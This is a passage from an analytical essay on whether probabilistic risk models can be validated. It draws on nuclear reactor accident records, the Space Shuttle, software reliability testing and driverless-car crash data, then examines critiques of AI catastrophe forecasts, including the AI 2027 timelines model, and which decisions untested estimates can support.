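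Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues reviewed the Reactor Safety Study in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978). They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they concluded that its error ranges were "greatly understated". The study had too little data, handled common-cause failures poorly and used some incorrect statistical methods. Other choices probably made the estimate too high. For example, it gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as operators did during the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant.

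The reviewers still considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the probability of a core melt was well below the upper limit implied by operating experience.

In January 1979 the NRC stopped treating the study's overall risk estimate as reliable. It still supported wider use of the method in the policy statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). Staff could use the study's probabilities to compare designs, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision.

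Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Pumps in the secondary cooling system failed, a relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open, and the reactor slowly lost coolant. The study had identified small leaks like this as a greater danger than the large pipe breaks that regulators worried about most. But it had not included the exact sequence, in which operators misread their instruments and turned off pumps they needed, and it had analysed a different make of reactor. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had warned that the NRC's priorities did not adequately reflect the study's findings about small leaks and human error.

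### Predicted and observed core damage

By the end of 2012, the world's power reactors had operated for about 15,000 reactor-years. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) and *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) show how much the observed accident rate depends on what one counts.

| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years | Observed rate per reactor-year |
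|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran's 2011 count, reported by Siu and colleagues | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Raju | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Raju, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 |
| United States only, from Siu and colleagues | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3,800 |

Three reactors melted down at Fukushima. Raju counts three accidents because all three reactors contributed operating time to the total, while Rose and Sweeting count one because the same tsunami caused them all. Counting three makes sense for an average rate per reactor, but a calculation that treats the three as independent makes the rate look more certain than it is.

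The two counts also differ on smaller accidents. Only Raju includes partial meltdowns in France and East Germany, and only Rose and Sweeting include a 1967 accident in Scotland. Because Rose and Sweeting count only four accidents, their 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548.

The 1975 estimate of 1 in 20,000 lies outside that interval. If it had been right for every reactor in the world, the chance of four or more accidents would have been 0.7%. But the study was about American reactors, not the Soviet design that exploded at Chernobyl. At the estimated rate, the chance of at least one accident in American reactors would have been about 17%, so the American record is compatible with the study's estimate and also with a much higher rate.

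*WASH-1400* (1981), an early defence of the study, used records from American, foreign and US Navy reactors to argue that the true rate was at most four times the estimate, which would be 1 in 5,000. Rose and Sweeting's later worldwide rate is slightly higher, although their interval includes 1 in 5,000.

Manufacturers give much lower estimates for newer designs. Areva estimated that core damage would occur about once in 1.4 million reactor-years in its EPR reactor, and Westinghouse estimated about once in 2 million for its AP1000. Raju argues that the worldwide record rules out rates this low with near certainty, even if reactors have become much safer over time.

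Siu and colleagues, who wrote for the NRC, object that pooling all reactors in this way treats them as interchangeable, though they differ in design, location and regulation, and operators have changed many of them after accidents. American plants' own estimates run from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Siu and colleagues are right that a worldwide average can't give the risk at a particular plant. But their objection doesn't confirm the manufacturers' figures, since testing those directly would take millions of reactor-years.

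Before the accident, the Fukushima operator's own risk estimates were about one in a million per reactor-year at full power, according to the National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014). They covered only problems that began inside the plant, not earthquakes or tsunamis. The operator also assumed that a reactor that lost power could get it from the one next door. The estimates might have been correct for the accidents they covered, but they were useless as forecasts of the total risk.

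### What the nuclear method was good for

Siu and colleagues respond to such failures by arguing that a probabilistic assessment describes what engineers currently know about how accidents could happen and lets them compare possible improvements, but is not meant to predict the future. The 1975 study drew attention to small leaks, human error, common-cause failures and the loss of all electrical power. Later assessments revealed further weaknesses, and plants changed equipment and procedures as a result.

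Regulators did not always act quickly on the weaknesses a study found. According to Bartel, the NRC did not issue a rule on the complete loss of power until 1988, thirteen years after the study identified the danger.

Parts of the nuclear models have also matched operating records. Pumps and generators fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates, and Siu and colleagues report that these were generally consistent with the values in the models. Estimates for whole safety systems agreed reasonably well with the records for four of the five types examined, and there was too little data on the fifth. Some early expert estimates of how often problems would start were too high, so experts do not always underestimate risk.

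These checks did not cover every way the parts could fail together or show whether the list of accidents was complete. For years, assessments concentrated on reactors at full power, until a French study in 1990 found that reactors at low power or shut down could be about as dangerous under some conditions. The high estimate in a published uncertainty range is often ten or more times the low one, yet the range usually leaves out doubt about the model itself.

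In the mid-1990s, US nuclear plants' own risk assessments implied about a 1% chance per year of core damage at one or more of them. More recent assessments imply about 0.5%. Siu and colleagues attribute the fall partly to safer plants and partly to changes in the models, so the estimates alone can't show how much safer the plants became.

### The Space Shuttle

In 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, found in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

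People also disagreed about the risk of failure for the main engines alone. Managers again put it at 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's engineers at the Marshall centre at 1 in 300. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

Feynman compared the managers' figure with the record of earlier rockets, which had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 24. He thought careful work on a mature design might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials answered that a crewed vehicle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

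He also criticised how officials used the results of earlier flights. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, in one case to a third of their radius. Because a seal had failed in an experiment only when cut one full radius deep, officials claimed a safety factor of three, even though the seals were not supposed to erode at all. NASA predicted the erosion with a formula fitted to scattered data, and the actual damage could be twice the prediction. Each successful flight nevertheless made officials more willing to accept the damage on the next one.

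The programme lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68. A fairer test of the estimates leaves out Challenger and the flights before it, because that accident prompted the inquiry. The 110 later missions included one loss, Columbia in 2003. The chance of at least one loss in those missions was 67% at the engineers' rate and 0.1% at the managers'. The later record favours the engineers' estimate over the managers' by more than 300 to 1.

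This was enough to discredit the managers' estimate, but it doesn't show that the engineers were well calibrated. The record of the 110 missions would be about half as likely if the true rate were 1 in 500 as if it were 1 in 100, and that difference is too small to decide between them. NASA also redesigned the boosters after Challenger, so the later missions used a somewhat different vehicle.

Columbia broke up because insulating foam from the external fuel tank had struck its wing during launch. Feynman had examined the boosters, engines and computers, and noted that no one had done a similar study of the tank or of the orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew. His estimate of the overall danger held up better than a list of the faults he knew about would have, because he also used the general history of rocket failures.

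### Whether different teams get the same answer

A risk estimate that depends heavily on who makes it is a poor forecast, and researchers can test for this dependence without waiting for accidents. In the European ASSURANCE project, which reported its results in 2002, seven teams separately assessed the same ammonia storage plant. Their estimates of how often the same accident would happen differed by orders of magnitude, and their estimates of the consequences differed greatly. An earlier European exercise had also found wide disagreement.

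The teams used different failure data, different assumptions about how a leak would develop, and different models of how the gas would spread. Yet the teams that estimated probabilities mostly agreed on which accidents were the most important. Such agreement helps a plant decide what to repair first.

Nuclear risk estimates vary similarly between countries. *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares Japanese and American reactors of the same general type and generation. It covers only accidents that begin inside the plant while it is running, excluding internal flooding. The average estimate was about 1 in 400,000 per reactor-year in Japan and 1 in 42,000 in the United States.

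Some of the difference may be real, since Japanese operators have added emergency equipment since Fukushima, and an earlier assessment found that one major addition roughly halved the estimated risk. But Japanese analysts also use lower failure rates for several important components, in some cases by a factor of about ten. Narukawa and colleagues could not separate these effects precisely. They conclude that a low estimate reflects an analyst's data and assumptions as well as the safety of the plant. A regulator who ranked AI developers by their own risk estimates would have the same difficulty.

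### Software and extremely low failure rates

Software fails when it encounters a situation that its designers handled wrongly, not by wearing out as a pump does, and every copy contains the same mistake. Two papers from 1993 explain why testing can't show that some safety-critical software meets its required failure rate, such as no more than one dangerous failure in a billion hours for aircraft controls.

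In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long the tests would take. A billion hours of testing is about 114,000 years, so even 1,000 computers running day and night would need 114 years to complete it, and a convincing result would take several times longer.

Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a tester can conclude from a long run without failures. If the tester starts with no real opinion about the failure rate, and the program runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will survive another T hours is

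t / (t + T)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has only a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000, and a 9% chance of surviving the next 10,000. A tester can justify a much stronger claim only if they had strong reasons for confidence before the test began.

Engineers have proposed several ways around the problem. One is to track how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix mistakes, and extrapolate the trend. But this still takes far too long at very low failure rates, and a fix can introduce a new mistake.

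Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million uses. But in a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli point out that engineers can't simply assume independence, and that testing for it at such low failure rates would again take far too long.

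Mathematical proof avoids the need for long tests because it can show that a program meets its specification in every case the proof covers, though the specification may still be wrong or incomplete. Littlewood and Rushby later suggested combining a complex program with a backup simple enough that it might contain no mistakes. Engineers could then multiply the complex program's failure rate by the probability that the backup has a mistake, without assuming that the two fail independently. This is an advance on the 1993 arguments, but someone still has to justify the probability for the backup.

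An AI model has no complete specification that it could be proved to meet, and a jailbreak that works on one copy will usually work on the others. The limits of testing therefore apply to AI models at least as strongly.

### Driverless cars

Road crashes are common enough to give a clear measure of risk within a few years. *Fortune*'s *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports an analysis by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

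So much driving allows a fairly precise estimate. In a hypothetical case where human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance and the driverless cars had 180, the estimated reduction would be 82%, with a range of about 79% to 85% from chance alone. The choice of comparison could affect the estimate more than chance does. Human drivers often don't report minor crashes and may drive on different roads or in worse weather, so analysts have to adjust the human figures.

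The evidence is much weaker for deaths. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles. Even if a driverless fleet had no fatal crashes in 270 million miles, a distance long enough to estimate its injury rate precisely, the 95% upper limit on its fatal crash rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, close to the human average.

The results also describe past versions of the software in the places where the cars drove, so they can't rule out an update that makes every car misread the same unusual sign. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and the incidents don't contradict its injury figures, but they show that several cars can mishandle an unusual situation despite a good average record.

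### What made validation possible

The successful tests in these industries had several features in common, and AI risk models have only some of them.

| Feature | Example elsewhere | AI risk models |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent outcomes | Injury crashes, pump failures | Present for bad outputs and some cybercrime, absent for catastrophes |
| A known number of opportunities | Miles, flights, reactor-years | Developers can count uses, but not secret attempts to cause harm |
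| Systems that stay similar | Standard components used for years | Mostly absent, because models and safeguards change within months |
| Consistent records of failures | Component failure data | Patchy, with incidents that nobody notices or reports |
| A specific estimate made beforehand | Core melts per reactor-year | Rare in developers' reports, which mostly use words |

Even the nuclear industry only partly meets these conditions. Raju notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps no comprehensive historical list of core-damage accidents, which is one reason counts of them differ.

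In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI developers of borrowing terms such as "safety case" while abandoning the practices behind them. They add that nuclear risk thresholds were set through broad public deliberation, whereas AI companies are largely setting their own. A legitimate threshold would make clear who had decided how much risk to accept, though it wouldn't make the estimates more accurate.

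Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probabilistic estimates with fixed safety requirements. They say that AI still needs a validated link between laboratory evaluations and real-world risk.

AI developers could start by collecting failure data on the safeguards that fail often. A nuclear analyst can look up how frequently diesel generators fail to start. Developers could keep similar records of how often a filter goes down, how long a new jailbreak works before someone fixes it, and how many planted test attacks the monitoring misses.

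## The dispute over model-derived forecasts and what they are good for

Critics of risk estimates from untested models make an argument with four steps:

1. Nobody has checked the risk model against outcomes.
2. Nobody therefore knows how large its error is.
3. A figure with an unknown error is not a forecast.
4. The figure should therefore not guide decisions.

Nobody has checked a complete model of catastrophic AI risk against outcomes, although researchers have tested some steps in these models, such as how much chatbots help novices in a laboratory. If two models' estimates of the same risk differ tenfold, at least one must be wrong by a factor of three or more. That is a minimum, since both could be wrong by much more in the same direction.

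Whether a figure with an unknown error counts as a forecast depends on the definition. People often make predictions without knowing how accurate they are, and others can score them later. But a regulator who compares an estimate with a threshold needs a source with a known track record, and an untested risk model has none.

Even so, to conclude that the figure should not guide decisions, a critic must also show that the likely errors are big enough to change the decision and that the decision-maker has something better to go on. Suppose the risk threshold is 1 in 1,000 a year. If a model gives 1 in 10, the estimate could be 50 times too high and the developer still should not deploy. If it gives 1 in 2,000, a true risk slightly more than twice as high would reverse the decision.

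### Mistaking the model for the world

Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, describe "model-land", a hypothetical world in which researchers judge simulations only against other simulations. Working there is comfortable because everything is well defined and every statistical method is valid. The mistake is to treat the share of simulation runs in which an event occurs as its real-world probability. They argue that anyone who presents a model's output at face value is implicitly judging the model's structure to be perfect.

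They worry most about what they call a Big Surprise, an important event that the model can't produce. Many central banks and academics used economic models with no financial sector, and those models may have been unable to produce a banking collapse like the one in 2007–8. Better parameter values would not have helped, just as more Monte Carlo runs can't reveal a route to harm that an AI risk model omits.

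Thompson and Smith distinguish two kinds of forecasting task. In a weather-like task, forecasters use the same model hundreds or thousands of times and soon learn the outcomes. In a climate-like task, they may make only one forecast, or the outcome may arrive long after they have replaced the model. Estimating the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe is a climate-like task, while forecasting how often a filter will fail next month is closer to a weather-like one.

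For weather-like tasks, repeated testing on new data shows how far to trust the model. For climate-like tasks, "Escape from Model-Land" recommends that experts state how much they expect the model to differ from reality. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, did this in 2013, when its experts judged that the global temperature in 2100 had only about a two-thirds chance of falling within the range that contained 90% of the models' results. This raised the chance of a result outside the range from 10% to about 33%.

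AI risk modellers could publish a similar judgement beside each Monte Carlo range. It would be harder to defend than a judgement about climate models, which scientists can at least check against past temperatures. A simpler precaution is to warn users when they should not interpret the output as usual, as the forecasting systems that Thompson and Smith work on do with a "purple light". An AI risk model could give this warning when a benchmark score lies outside the range that the experts considered.

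Thompson and Smith do not want to discard untested models. They write that "The choice is not between model-land or nothing", so they would not accept the argument's last step as a general rule. But they also do not think that being the best available model is reason enough to use it. For example, a detailed weather forecast for this date next year contains less information than the historical record for the date, so a forecaster would do better without the detailed forecast.

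They judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular decision. They advised a group of charities that has 72 hours after an alert to decide whether to release emergency funds. Forecasts of a heatwave in Pakistan were reliable enough several days ahead for the charities to act on them. For some other hazards, the advisers expected the forecasts to contain almost no useful information, in which case the charities should decide on social, economic and practical grounds.

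### Unreliable probabilities and public policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger claim about estimates of human extinction from AI. They say a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways: by induction from past cases, by deduction from a trusted theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

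Car insurers use induction when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. There is no comparable set of cases for human extinction by AI. For asteroids, scientists combine induction with deduction. They extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. The uncertainties about AI concern technology and governance, for which there is no theory comparable to physics.

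That leaves judgement, and the judgements differ enormously. In the 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them said 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that track records can settle the disagreement, because scoring rules hardly penalise people who overstate rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same, except that he says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show, using the logarithmic scoring rule, that the first is better.

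That number depends on the two forecasters answering different questions, nearly all of them about fairly common events. If they answered the same questions, all about events rarer than 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. So the problem is less hopeless than the essay suggests, but nobody has a thousand resolved forecasts of AI disasters.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give a non-statistical reason for rejecting these numbers in policy. Governments owe an explanation to the people whose freedom they restrict, and an unsupported guess does not provide one. They apply this argument only to public policy, and accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers.

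Some critics of model-derived forecasts object to using high risk estimates to justify restricting AI. In a safety case, a developer usually uses a low estimate to justify exposing the public to a risk. An estimate that is too unreliable to justify a ban is also too unreliable to justify a release. Which side must prove its case then depends on whether society treats release or restriction as the default, which cannot be settled with a risk model.

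Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about the lack of past cases is also weaker for some harms in safety cases than for extinction. Fraud and ransomware have many precedents, even if the records are poor. They also support forecasting AI milestones, such as benchmark results and economic effects, because a forecaster who has predicted earlier milestones well will probably predict later ones well.

### The criticism of the AI 2027 timelines model

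The best-known dispute about a model-derived AI forecast concerns milestones of this kind. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The group published a model alongside it of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply.

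One version of the model starts from METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that an AI system completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human. The forecasters set the starting value at 15 minutes and extrapolated until the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder. They gave about 40% weight to a curve on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

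4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, pointed out a strange property of this curve. However large n becomes, the total never exceeds 45 months, so the time horizon reaches infinity before the end of 2029 whatever its starting value. Suppose the goal is 16 doublings away, which takes about 37 months. If the starting horizon were 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the goal would be 36 doublings further away, but the curve would reach it only eight months later.

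titotal, a computational physicist, did not claim that this alone made the curve wrong, since it might still be a good approximation over a short period. The complaint was that the forecasters had too little evidence for choosing it. They had also treated the 10% as certain, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. At 5% the curve would reach infinity after 90 months, and at 15% after 30.

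Two of the model's creators, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, accepted some of the criticisms and dropped one of their arguments for the curve. They replied that they could not test every component against data without leaving out important factors, and that theirs was still the least bad model available. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models* also accepts much of the critique, and its author had already set the probability of the disputed curve to about zero when experimenting with the code. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* welcomes the challenge but finds that titotal sometimes demands too close a fit to past data.

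Thompson and Smith's objection about year-ahead weather forecasts can also be raised against the "least bad" defence. A complicated model has to do better than a simple extrapolation of the existing trend, and it may fail to do so even if it is better than other complicated models.

### Faults in the model and the accuracy of its forecasts

How well a model is built does not determine whether its forecasts are accurate. *AI 2027* made many specific predictions, so its authors could check some of them within a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the forecast quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%. In mid-2025, the best AI system scored 74.5% on a standard test of fixing software, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted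 $18 billion.

Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the criticised model, so the model did well on this measure. They grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on a graph of the model that the forecasters had publicised, because the forecasters had drawn the graph incorrectly.

This success is little evidence for or against the disputed curve. After one year, an ordinary exponential with a 4.5-month doubling time gives a horizon of about 95 minutes and the disputed curve gives about 115, a small difference compared with the measurement uncertainty. After three years, the exponential gives 64 hours and the disputed curve gives nearly 10,000 hours. A model can therefore match the data for a year without providing any evidence about the later years of the forecast, which are the ones people care about.

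The forecasters revised their expectations several times during 2026, by then using a successor model called the AI Futures Model. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coer from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defined an automated coder as AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose the AI. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in forecasts based on time horizons. It was unclear which horizon, if any, corresponded to an automated coder, and people disagreed strongly about the shape of the curve. The update added other methods, based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

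METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up, which put this acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model.

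All the forecasters now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The outcomes are not yet known, so nobody can score the original forecast.

A surprise of this size is good evidence against a model. If a reader had thought there was a 20% chance that the AI Futures Model was seriously wrong about acceleration, and that such a speed-up had a 30% chance in that case and a 4% chance otherwise, the speed-up should raise the 20% to about 65%. The evidence would be weaker if the true speed-up were near the bottom of METR's range. Still, the forecasters learned within months that something in the model was probably wrong, and they began looking for the cause. Outsiders could test a developer's risk model in the same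 way if it also predicted things they could soon observe.

The verdict on a forecast also depends on the measurement used. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI is far less capable at messy real-world work than benchmarks suggest. According to the essay, the length of real tasks AI could complete at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario implied. A forecaster could cite METR's estimate as proof of having been too cautious, or these data as proof of the opposite. Developers can avoid such disputes by stating in advance which measurement would count against their estimate.

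### The defence of uncertain numbers

Clymer and colleagues consider an uncertain model generally more helpful than none, but they do not think every decision needs one. Experts can judge the result directly if attackers would need almost no time to get past the safeguards, or far more time than the AI assistant saves them, and the uplift model is for results in between.

Those are also the results where a moderate error in the model is most likely to change the decision. But an expert who doesn't use the model still has to judge how many people will attempt an attack and how long they will persist. If the expert does this privately, no one else can find the mistake. With a formula, a critic can replace one input and see how the result changes, as titotal did with the timelines model.

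Verbal ratings can also hide large differences in risk. If a catastrophe would kill a million people, a yearly probability of 0.01% means 100 expected deaths a year, and a probability of 1% means 10,000. An assessor could call either probability "very low". Narayanan and Kapoor reply that readers turn the numbers back into words anyway. They cite Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15%. This is a good objection to publishing a single number without an explanation, but it is weaker against publishing the calculation, because readers then have much more than a number to interpret.

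Jackson and colleagues report doubts among participants at their workshop about whether the available data justify very detailed risk models, which can give a false sense of accuracy and become too sensitive to poorly supported assumptions. Participants suggested combining several weak sources of evidence to estimate at least the order of magnitude of a risk. An estimate of "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 a year" leaves a hundredfold uncertainty but is still more informative than "very low".

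The strongest reason for using numbers is that events can prove them wrong. Lifland and colleagues' model gave the speed-up a probability below 4%, so when it happened they could report that the model had failed. If they had called the speed-up "unlikely", they could have argued that unlikely things sometimes happen. This advantage is small for estimates of rare catastrophes, because there are almost no outcomes to check them against. A developer can gain more by using the same risk model to predict frequent events, such as how many accounts it will ban next quarter.

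### Judgement, averages and panels

Decision-makers who reject a risk model have to rely on something else, and the alternatives also lack a record on rare events.

One alternative to a model is direct judgement by people who know the field. They can consider factors that no formula includes, but they can still be surprised. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR later estimated Anthropic's total speed-up at about 2 times. This is a single example, but it shows that the AI Futures Model was not alone in underestimating the change.

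Another option is to average several risk models, which Jackson and colleagues favour. The result can depend heavily on the method of averaging. Suppose one model puts the yearly risk at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000. Their ordinary average is about 1 in 200, while their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 1 in 3,200. If each model has an equal chance of being right, the ordinary average is the correct one, and it depends almost entirely on the model with the higher estimate. But both models could be wrong, and Thompson and Smith see no clear reason why the spread of results from several imperfect models should represent real probabilities.

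Participants in the workshop also discussed an AI counterpart to the IPCC, which would compare independently built risk models and publish an overall view. They recognized that the IPCC works by consensus, which lets governments that prefer low estimates put pressure on it. Jackson and colleagues write that the IPCC has historically understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of model projections. AI developers have strong commercial reasons to apply similar pressure.

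A third alternative is to ask a panel of human or AI forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard that shows the median forecast of four leading AI models. In September 2026 the dashboard showed these probabilities of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity. The institute had asked a panel of human experts a similar question in May and June.

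| Period | Four AI models (median) | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute bases its confidence partly on a benchmark of forecasting questions, on which an AI model matched superforecasters in July 2026. This result is impressive, but skill on such questions may not carry over to rare catastrophes. AI models trained on much the same material could also make the same mistakes, so the fivefold range may understate the real uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues cite research that found such models unreliable as a source of initial probabilities, partly because they favour situations common in their training data.

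None of these alternatives has a known error for rare catastrophes, so a risk model's unknown error is no reason to prefer them. They can still supplement a model. A panel can raise the model's estimate to allow for routes to harm that the model omits, and the panel can be required to explain which of the model's inputs it disagrees with.

### Which uses an untested estimate can support

Finding the input that most affects the forecast is the use that requires the least accuracy from a model. The forecast can be badly wrong as long as the model is roughly right about how the inputs combine. In the timelines model, the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last mattered far more than the starting time horizon, so a researcher with limited time should have investigated that assumption. Thompson and Smith recommend looking for this "relevant dominant uncertainty" and improving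 that part of the model first.

Ranking safeguards requires more. In this made-up example, attackers either use the developer's service or steal a copy of the AI model. Better filters would prevent half of the successful attacks through the service, and better security would prevent 80% of those that use a stolen copy. Three risk models give different expected numbers of successful attacks per year.

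| | Few attackers | Many attackers | Mostly theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks through the service | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| Attacks with a stolen copy | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| Total | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| Prevented by better filters | 0.0045 | 0.045 | 0.0010 |
| Prevented by better security | 0.0008 | 0.008 | 0.0064 |

The "many attackers" model gives a total ten times that of the "few attackers" model, but both rank filters well ahead of security. The models differ only in the number of attackers, which scales every estimate by the same factor and so leaves the ranking unchanged. A developer who can add only one safeguard can therefore choose the filters without knowing which model is right.

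The "mostly theft" model has the same total as the "few attackers" model but reverses the ranking, because it divides the attacks differently between the two routes. Models with the same total can therefore support different decisions. A model that left out theft would assign no value to better security. Before relying on a ranking, a developer should check whether it holds under changes to the model's structure as well as its inputs.

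Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether the best safeguard is worth its price, because that also depends on the size of the estimate. If each attack causes $1 billion of damage and better filters cost $10 million a year, the filters save only $4.5 million a year according to the "few attackers" model but $45 million according to the "many attackers" model.

Tracking change over time works for a similar reason. If a risk model always gives a tenth of the true risk, a doubling in its estimate still means the risk has doubled. A developer can use such changes to decide when to investigate, which is one purpose of the continuing safeguard tests that Clymer and colleagues describe. This fails if the error changes, for example when attackers switch from chatbots to agents that the risk model was not built for.

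Comparing estimates over time also fails when someone changes the model without saying so. The Forecasting Research Institute selects the four highest-scoring AI models that meet its rules, so newer models will replace those on the panel. A jump in the median might then reflect the new members rather than an increase in risk. The institute could measure this effect by having the old and new panels answer the same questions at each changeover. Jackson and colleagues suggest that risk modellers record every assumption and the evidence for it, so that they know which ones to revisit when a more capable AI system or a new kind of attack appears.

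A comparison with a threshold depends on the absolute size of the estimate. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 1,000 a year, and analysts have good reason to believe the estimate is wrong by no more than a factor of 30. An estimate above 3 in 100 shows the risk is too high, and one below 1 in 30,000 shows it is acceptable. An estimate between those two values is not enough to tell whether the risk is acceptable. For rare AI catastrophes, nobody has yet been able to justify any such limit on the error.

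In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, their comments on draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, Schuett, Williams and colleagues therefore advise against deciding whether to deploy an AI system by comparing risk estimates with risk thresholds. They work at the nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) but were giving their own views. They would use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, which define what a system must not be able to do without adequate safeguards. They think risk estimates could also be one consideration among several in an overall judgement.

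Schuett and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, because risk thresholds are better grounded in principle but evaluators can measure capabilities more reliably than risk. A developer who fixes a capability threshold in advance also can't adjust the risk model after seeing an inconvenient result. But the capability threshold still depends on an uncertain risk estimate. If a risk model equates a benchmark score of 60% with a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, and the true risk at that score is ten times higher, a system that scores just under 60% could be released with a yearly risk of almost 1 in 100. Schuett and colleagues also recommend that developers validate their evaluations and risk estimates, using methods such as human uplift studies and monitoring after release.

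Licensing a deployment is the most demanding use of a risk estimate, because the regulator must conclude that the total risk is low enough, including any risk the model leaves out. An untested estimate can't support that conclusion by itself. Jackson and colleagues report agreement that an organisation should not audit a developer's risk model if it also provides services to that developer. They add that thresholds fixed in advance will probably require simpler and more repeatable models than exploratory research does. These measures would make estimates harder to manipulate, but an independent auditor could still overlook a route to harm that the developer also overlooked.

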